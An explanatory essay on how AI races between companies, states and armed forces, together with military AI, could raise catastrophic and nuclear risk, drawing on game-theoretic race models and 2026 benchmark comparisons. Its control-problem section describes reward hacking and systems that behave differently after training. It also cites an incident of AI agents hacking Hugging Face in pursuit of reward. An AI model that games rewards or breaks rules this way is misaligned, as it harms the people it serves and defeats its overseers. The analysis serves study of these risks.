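# How an AI race and weaponised AI could cause global catastrophe

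## What an AI race, weaponised AI and the control problem are

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states act mainly to develop more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. Weaponised AI is AI built into weapons, used in military decisions, or used to make cyber or biological weapons. Some researchers and officials fear that either could end in catastrophe. This differs from the more familiar fear that humans will lose control of AI, although discussions often conflate the three.

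In an AI race, two or more developers compete to be first. Testing a new model takes time in which a rival may release something better, so each developer has a reason to test less. A model can then reach users with undiscovered faults and unfinished safeguards. Harm follows when the model fails at something important, or when it gives a criminal help that longer testing would have led the developer to block. If each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others may do so, they are in a race to the bottom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes competitive pressure that drives people to deploy AI unsafely even though this serves no one's interest.

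Weaponised AI could lead to catastrophe once an armed force or terrorist group adopts it. An armed force adopts AI because it expects to see, aim or decide faster than its enemy, and a terrorist group might do so because it lacks experts of its own. AI can give them new weapons, such as a pathogen that the terrorist group could not have designed unaided, or an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. It can also speed up decisions, so that commanders have less time to check an alarm or call off an attack. The result could be a war that people might have stopped if they had had more time to think, or mass killing by people who could not have carried it out without AI.

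An AI race can add to the danger from weaponised AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would hasten the automation of warfare, and a model that a company releases in haste may help somebody make a weapon. Either a race or weaponised AI could also lead to a loss of control if its makers cannot control the hurriedly built system, but either could cause a catastrophe without this. Other writers classify the risks differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put autonomous weapons under the AI race and bioterrorism under malicious use. Another common scheme divides the risks into accidents, misuse and structural risk, which arises from the incentives and situation AI creates, without a malfunction or a malicious user.

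### Control, power and the scale of harm

The control problem is the problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend and keeping them under those operators' control. This is difficult partly because developers using reinforcement learning, a central training method, cannot give a system their intentions directly. They instead reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to collect the reward. A system that behaves well in training may also behave differently later, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

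Aligned AI is AI that does what its operators intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, in 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The system did as they intended, generating 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. An aligned AI in this sense could also help to start a war. That may sound like a contradiction because many writers use "aligned" to describe AI whose goals are good for humanity.

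Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A system that outdid the best chemists, hackers and generals at their own work would qualify, but one that only beat every grandmaster at chess would not. Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimated dates for AGI have since moved much earlier. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, with each generation building a better successor. It could also be long, or shortages of chips and other physical limits could block it.

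A sudden jump of that kind matters to states because it might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A state might come close to this if its AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher carrying its rivals' nuclear missiles, so that they could no longer retaliate. Whether any AI could do this is in doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as a sceptic, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them.

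The prospect alone can set off a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose the United States expands its AI programme for fear of falling behind, and China sees this as a bid for dominance and expands its own. Both have then spent more and neither feels safer, even though both may have wanted only to avoid defeat.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills on the order of 100 million people or does comparable harm. One example is the Black Death, which killed 200 million people according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, by a sect that hoped to bring about the end of the world, killed 13 people, far too few to count as a global catastrophe. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The Black Death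 was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered, but a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make its overthrow permanently impossible would be one, even if it killed few people. Much of the argument about AI and war depends on the difference between global and existential catastrophes, since a war could kill hundreds of millions and still leave survivors who rebuild.

### Three competitions

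People who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of three competitions, which have different prizes and put pressure on different people.

Companies compete for customers and investors, on price as well as capability. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026, shortly before an expected stock-market debut, it priced the model below the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Companies are under pressure to release models soon and cheaply, and that pressure comes as much from firms in the same city as from abroad.

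States compete for general AI capability, meaning AI that is good at almost everything and so adds to a country's wealth and power. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Governments can also try to slow a rival down. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The two governments may have different goals, however. Kyle Chan told the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, and that AGI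 is not their goal. People disagree about whether this amounts to a race between states.

Armed forces compete for military AI that gives them better drones, quicker targeting, and stronger cyber attack and defence. They measure success against a particular enemy and do not always need the best general model, since a drone can recognise a tank with a small, specialised program. A country could therefore lead in drones while trailing in chatbots. Chan treats China's military effort as separate from its civilian plans, and says the country's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and offence.

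The competitions affect one another, because companies sell to armies and governments ration the chips that companies need. A lead in one is still poor evidence of a lead in another, although commentators regularly treat it as good evidence. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, which means programming the part of a website that visitors see. Based on that result, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead in the AI race. But *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, found the same model well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter much more to an army than front-end coding does.

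*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, describes a similar confusion in American debate. People who fear that China is catching up point to its engineers, its electricity, its data or the popularity of its free models, and draw conclusions from these about who will build the most capable AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but Qian argues that it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into computing. The confusion also matters in practice, because a safety standard for commercial chatbots might ease the contest among companies without affecting the one among armies.

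### Who is competing in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field, and first place has lately passed between them within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a composite of several tests, launched a new version of its index in late October, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leading at 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Carbon stayed slightly ahead of Fable on a test of business tasks. The main Chinese developers are the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on the index in late November, with 47 points, according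 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese companies work with much less hardware than the American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

Whether a leader can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead in time, which is hard to work out from index points. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how many months open-weight models, whose core parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

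The test was lenient, because Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers do not always release their best systems.

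Epoch AI's four-month figure is the lag for open-weight models, not for China, although Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and some American ones are open, such as Google's Gemma 4. The figure could therefore overstate China's lag if China's best model were closed, or understate it if the best open-weight model were American. Epoch AI estimates the gap between the two countries separately. Its estimate, with data up to December 2025, is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

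Other measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, traces the finding that the gap is shrinking to scores from Arena, a site that ranks models largely by users' votes between pairs of answers.

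Much of the spread in these estimates seems to come from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, so that developers could not tune their models to them. CAISI is not neutral, and The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that it probably has a political agenda. Still, its estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's seven, and the evidence better supports a lag of somewhat more than half a year for the first half of 2026. The American chip rule may have lengthened the lag since then. All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test, so we can infer little from them about what companies hold back and almost nothing about what armed forces have.

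Would solving the control problem also remove most of the danger from racing and weaponised AI? Do developers and armed forces give up safety when they compete, or do customers, courts and the fear of accidents keep them from doing so? Would humanity fully recover from the damage? Can rivals hold back when each suspects that the other will not?

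## The case that competition leads developers to release unsafe AI

An AI company that spends longer testing a model gives its rivals time to overtake it, and fixing faults takes up engineers and chips that it could have used for its next model. A company that skips this work gets ahead, but if its model then causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. It therefore hurries more than it would if it had to pay for all the damage. Its rivals face the same choice, and each one that speeds up puts more pressure on the rest.

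The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this gap between private and total losses the hazard externality. Suppose a catastrophe would ruin three companies of equal size, and one of them can gain a month by taking a shortcut that makes the catastrophe slightly more likely. That company counts only its own possible loss, which is a third of the companies' combined loss. It also ignores losses to the public, which could be far larger.

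Delay protects people only if developers learn something from it. Otherwise, it just prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's model, safety researchers build up knowledge that also makes later, more capable AI systems safer. Under Gan's assumptions, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

The case also depends on companies benefiting from releasing AI early. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several ways they could. The first company to market may patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips and talent before its rivals do. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter it, and the paper cites researchers who argue that these benefits often outweigh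 those of being first. If this holds for AI, companies have much less reason to skimp on safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so precautions always slow a team down. If the winner's safety level is $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The other teams never finish their AIs, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

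Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the losers each get $1 - e$, where $e$ is "enmity", or how much a team minds another winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals, for example if it is a company that would lose all its customers to the winner.

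In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the laggard can make up for its lower capability by choosing a level just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth almost 0.5 to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.4, because the leader has an 80 per cent chance of success and its success is worth 0.5 to the laggard. The laggard therefore chooses the lower safety level and overtakes the leader.

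The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.6. The laggard would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and it can get 0.3 by losing (0.6 × 0.5), so it no longer gains by overtaking. The leader wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. More generally, if the leader has safety $s$ and a lead of $\Delta$, the laggard gains by overtaking whenever $s - \Delta$ is greater than $(1 - e)s$, which means whenever $s$ is above $\Delta/e$. The leader's safety therefore settles at its lead divided by enmity, or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

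Both teams would have been better off if the leader had been able to take every precaution, with the leader getting 1 instead of 0.6 and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.3. Neither team is foolish or indifferent to disaster, but the leader would lose out by being more cautious as long as the laggard can exploit that caution.

The same rule gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity:

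| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A lead of 0.3 is big enough for a team to go three tenths of the way from no precautions to total safety without falling behind. Nobody knows how large any real company's lead is on that scale, so these percentages are not forecasts. The table is more useful for comparisons. It shows that a narrow lead is dangerous even when the teams mind losing only a little, but with a comfortable lead the danger arises only if they mind a lot.

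Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose each team promises half of its winnings to causes that all the teams value as highly as winning itself. Losing is then half as bad for each team, so an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.25, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose total safety. They also point out that in the original model a disaster hurts every team equally. A team that expected to be hurt less would presumably take more risks.

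### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have, from zero up to a maximum of $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill counts for more than recklessness. When $n$ teams know each other's capabilities and $\mu$ is no larger than $e$, the average risk is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

When $\mu$ and enmity are both 0.5, this comes to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. With more teams, the gap between the best and the second-best is likely to be smaller.

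However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, because strong ones expect to win anyway, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ at 5, the formula for this case gives a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

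Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that better information often increases the danger in their model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that better information about rivals tends to reduce the danger in models of ordinary arms races, where states accumulate weapons they already know how to make. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for two teams with an enmity of 1 and $\mu$ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

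A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' is as likely to win as any other. Cutting corners on safety would improve its chance a little, but it might then build a dangerous AI when it could well have built a safe one. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones see that they will probably lose unless they cut corners, but a weak team that does so wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, even a very strong team cuts corners if it sees another close behind. At least when capabilities vary widely, two strong teams are much more likely to be close together than all the teams are to be weak.

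Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but their results show that it does not always apply. If both skill and enmity count for little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. With two teams and both $\mu$ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private. The safest case, in which teams do not know even their own capabilities, is hard to imagine among today's companies, because they publish test results. In October 2026 the two leaders were one point apart on a widely used index.

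### How later models change the picture

In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues model races between states and let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When their measure of decisiveness is 1, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time, and when it is 50, the same lead wins 99 per cent of the time. In an indecisive race, a state gains little by neglecting safety, so the risk is usually lower. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its lead divided by enmity, exactly as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

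Public knowledge of capabilities is also less of a danger when luck plays a larger part in the race. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6, at which a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races public knowledge was safer, because states that found they were far apart competed less and those that were close together had less to gain from recklessness.

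Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. The Soviet Union's public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. Secrecy made another race worse. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These examples fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the examples are better evidence that rivals hurry than that rivals neglect safety.

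It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, which fairly describes most new AI models. But a company that spends more on research still cannot be sure which idea will work.

Their model also covers races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running its own dangerous tests. This makes competitors less careful, because each knows that its own precautions give only partial protection while the other's system remains unsafe. Companies releasing AI products are in this position, since the company in second place keeps releasing models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, suggests that better safety techniques may help less than hoped, because competitors may respond by taking more risks, much as a driver with better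 brakes might drive faster.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms put more into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. A chief executive could therefore sincerely warn that AI may kill everyone and still spend billions building it.

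Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that whether governments should restrict firms' computing power depends on how many firms there are. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and when there are many firms it also makes AGI more dangerous. When there are few, the firms use enough of the extra resources for safety to make AGI less dangerous, so restricting resources could increase the danger.

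Gan tries to estimate how much competition adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power each company could devote to making AI more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. Gan attributes roughly two thirds of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the hazard externality.

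These numbers deserve little weight. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the calculation as illustrative. Gan also assumed how fast the companies would race and set the strength of the contest to match, so the finding that the contest matters a great deal partly reflects that assumption. If racing carried a 25 per cent risk instead, the contest would account for 44 per cent of the difference. The estimate does suggest that making companies pay for the harm they cause might not be enough, since they would still want to be first.

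### When unsafe development spreads

In all these models, competitors calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead tend to copy whoever is doing well. Development takes many rounds, and in each round a developer can be safe or unsafe. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and work faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

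In a simple model of a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Unsafe developers work $s$ times as fast as safe ones and suffer a setback with probability $p$. If two developers are both safe, they share the prize. If both are unsafe, they share it sooner, which makes it worth $s$ times as much per round, but each keeps its share only with probability $1 - p$. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if $s(1 - p) < 1$, or equivalently if $p > 1 - 1/s$. If unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, the risk of a setback must be above 33 per cent for this to hold.

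But an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize. Others see its success and copy it, so unsafe development still spreads whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/(3s)$, or 78 per cent in the same example. When $p$ is between 33 and 78 per cent, all developers would prefer that everyone develop safely, but they all end up developing unsafely, so rules that enforced safety would make them all better off. With more than two developers, the problem extends to even higher risks, because it is more likely that at least one of them will be reckless and win.

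When the risk is below 33 per cent, developers as a group do better by being unsafe, so enforcing safety would leave them worse off. The case for enforcement is even weaker in a long race, where the prize is so distant that developers care more about their income in each round. Safe developers usually do well in such a race without any rules, and at some low levels of risk Han and colleagues would encourage developers to take more chances.

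In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the reckless developer, and Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. The results therefore don't imply that a 30 per cent chance of global catastrophe is acceptable. If a setback could also kill millions of bystanders, enforcing safety would be worthwhile at far lower risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also earned more. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was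 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to act unsafely if their rival had done so in the previous round, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, so both patterns should be tested again, preferably with people who make such decisions at work.

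### Do customers and courts reward safety?

Companies in most industries compete without regularly causing disasters. A company that sells a dangerous product loses customers, gets sued and damages its reputation, so companies have good reason to be careful. Competition can even improve safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible "race to the top", in which companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The paper leaves open whether this would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

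Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, accept that markets often reward safety. But they argue that the rewards are probably weaker for AI than in other industries, partly because customers cannot tell how safe a system is. Passengers cannot judge an aircraft's software by looking at it, and an AI model is harder to inspect, since even experts struggle to explain its behaviour. A customer who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will not pay extra for the safe one. The developer may not know either, so it could spend too little on safety while believing that its product is safe.

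Markets also fail when a product harms people who did not buy it. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks, because nearly all the victims of an engineered pandemic would be bystanders. A programmer who wants help with a website gains almost nothing when a company spends months making sure its model will not help terrorists, and may find the resulting refusals annoying. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that different business models may increase or reduce the demand for safe and secure AI.

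Liability law could protect bystanders by letting them sue, but a bankrupt company cannot compensate millions of victims, and nobody can sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability could still deter companies. A developer that releases an unsafe system does not know whether it will fail mildly or catastrophically, since both kinds of failure can have the same cause. Fear of being sued over a moderate accident could therefore prevent a much larger one.

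That is a good reply where moderate accidents are likely and courts would make the developer pay for them. It is less convincing for a model that works well for millions of customers and does great harm only when a terrorist uses it, because there may be no smaller accidents for the developer to fear. The reply also depends on courts holding the developer responsible, and in 2019 Askell and colleagues found it uncertain who would be liable for harm that autonomous systems do to the public.

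Concern for reputation restrains companies most when they expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. A company that expects the next model to decide who dominates the industry has less reason to worry about its reputation in ten years. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to examine a bad case. They do not believe this is true, noting that employees at technology firms have shown concern about the social effects of their work, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Still, a company that would prefer to take fewer risks, as they believe many AI companies would, may be unwilling to do so alone if it expects a less careful rival to overtake it.

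## The case that military AI makes nuclear war more likely

Much of the case that military AI makes nuclear war more likely is based on how a nuclear-armed state might react to falling behind in AI. It may worry that its weapons no longer protect it, and take risks to restore that protection. The argument applies even if humans keep control of AI and no leader wants a nuclear war.

### Why the ability to retaliate deters attack

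Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Anyone who attacks a state with this capability must expect to lose cities in return. If both sides have it, each can take time in a crisis to find out whether an alarm is real, because it could still retaliate after an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that this situation, known as mutually assured destruction, eventually led both the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the role of pre-emptive attack in their nuclear war plans.

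Second-strike capability also protects weak states from strong ones, as James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares intense conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and those since to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Nuclear weapons therefore make conquest very unlikely, but they do not rule out war.

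States preserve their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely by hiding some of their weapons on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. If AI could find these weapons, or if leaders believed it could, leaders would have much less reason to wait until they were attacked before launching their own weapons.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

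To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to locate every hidden launcher, track each one until a weapon reached it, and destroy them all at about the same time. AI could help by searching satellite images and sonar recordings far faster than human analysts can. Horowitz and colleagues add that autonomous vessels could follow nuclear-armed submarines. The attacker might then hope to shoot down the few missiles that survived.

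A first strike would have to be almost perfect to prevent retaliation. Suppose the rival has 60 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance that none did would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 5 per cent. If AI raised the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying every launcher would rise to about 55 per cent. The attacker would still face about a 45 per cent chance of retaliation, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

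The threatened state would act before any attack came. It could build more launchers and decoys, keep bombers in the air, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vessels. It could also plan to fire as soon as it detected an attack, before the incoming missiles hit its own. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, which removed one legal obstacle to a build-up (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). All these steps could be purely defensive, but the other side would see only a rival with more weapons that were readier to fire.

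In a crisis, the fear that a rival's AI can find a state's submarines could do harm even if the AI can't. The state cannot easily check whether its submarines have been found, and if they have, waiting may cause it to lose the ability to retaliate. The rival knows this and has to worry that the state will fire early, which gives the rival a reason to fire first. In a chapter of the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state in this position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

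Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the same day, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. An AI might improve the plan, but without such a rehearsal it could not give its owner a trustworthy estimate of the odds. Some of the information it needed would not exist in advance, such as the route a commander will take if he chooses it by tossing a coin.

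The defender can also make the attacker's task harder in many ways. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the problem as hard as the defender likes. If AI made missile defence much better, a state could deliver its bombs another way. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

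This is a strong objection to the idea that a leader would calmly plan a first strike because an AI had predicted success. It is less reassuring about the years when states are still adapting. Fearon acknowledges that the speed and effectiveness of countermeasures depend on politics and organisation, so a slow-moving state could be exposed for a while. Some of his countermeasures would also be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city as a deterrent could go off by accident, and its discovery could start a war.

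Fearon also accepts that, in an intense crisis, the temptation to strike first could raise the risk of war through mutual fear. His remedy is to make second-strike forces more robust. He and the pessimists disagree less than they seem to, because he mainly denies that a first strike would work, while their main concern is that leaders may fear it would. Horowitz and colleagues also cite a somewhat reassuring historical argument, made by the political scientist Dan Reiter in 1995, that pre-emptive wars almost never happen.

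### AI in early warning and nuclear command

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that leaders use to order, launch or hold back nuclear weapons. Many countries automated parts of it long ago, including some early warning and missile targeting. According to Horowitz and colleagues, these older systems generally follow rules that experts wrote by hand. They are reliable in predictable conditions but often fail in new ones. Machine learning copes better with messy data, but an enemy can cause errors by doctoring the signals it receives or corrupting the data it learns from.

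In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious governments were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning in nuclear operations. The American armed forces have since made plans that bring machine learning and nuclear operations closer together. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the services, with AI organising and analysing the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI could therefore shape what commanders see before they decide, though this does not mean that an AI would order a launch.

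An early-warning AI would have to recognise a nuclear attack without real examples to train on, because nobody has ever launched nuclear missiles at a nuclear-armed state. It would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. A system that assessed a thousand harmless events a day, such as satellite launches and odd reflections, and misclassified only one in a million as an attack would still raise a false alarm about once every three years. Since real attacks are much rarer than that, an officer should assume that almost any alarm is false, even from a system this accurate.

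If a state feared that a first strike would kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces, it might want a system that could retaliate without them. Rendall and colleagues treat the Soviet "dead hand", which was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had destroyed the leadership, as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The Soviet Union automated much of the process, but by most accounts a few officers in a protected bunker would still have had the last word. An AI that could judge whether an attack had taken place would make it easier to remove those officers.

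A dead hand gives leaders less reason to fire at the first alarm, because they can be confident of retaliation even if they are killed. But the system might wrongly detect an attack and launch when few people, or none, are able to stop it.

Horowitz and colleagues expect such automation to appeal more to states the more they fear for their second-strike capability. If AI seems able to find submarines, it therefore also gives weaker states a reason to automate retaliation. A government that fears a coup might automate too, to limit control of its weapons to a few trusted people. Another motive is to make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control over whether to carry them out.

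Fear can also come from doubts about a state's own equipment. If leaders suspect that hackers have entered their command network, they may mistake an ordinary failure during a crisis for the start of an attack. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may also miss a real intrusion and enter a confrontation overconfident. Fearon recommends rigorously separating command systems from outside networks and protecting messages with random codes printed on paper. He also sees a small benefit in the suspicion, because if neither side can be sure that its systems will work, both may hesitate to begin a complicated operation.

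### Less time to decide and too much trust in machines

An AI could contribute to a nuclear war without controlling any weapon, by giving advice that is fast and usually right. An officer who has seen it be right hundreds of times may stop checking its advice, and in a crisis may have no time to check. Researchers call this habit of deferring to machines automation bias.

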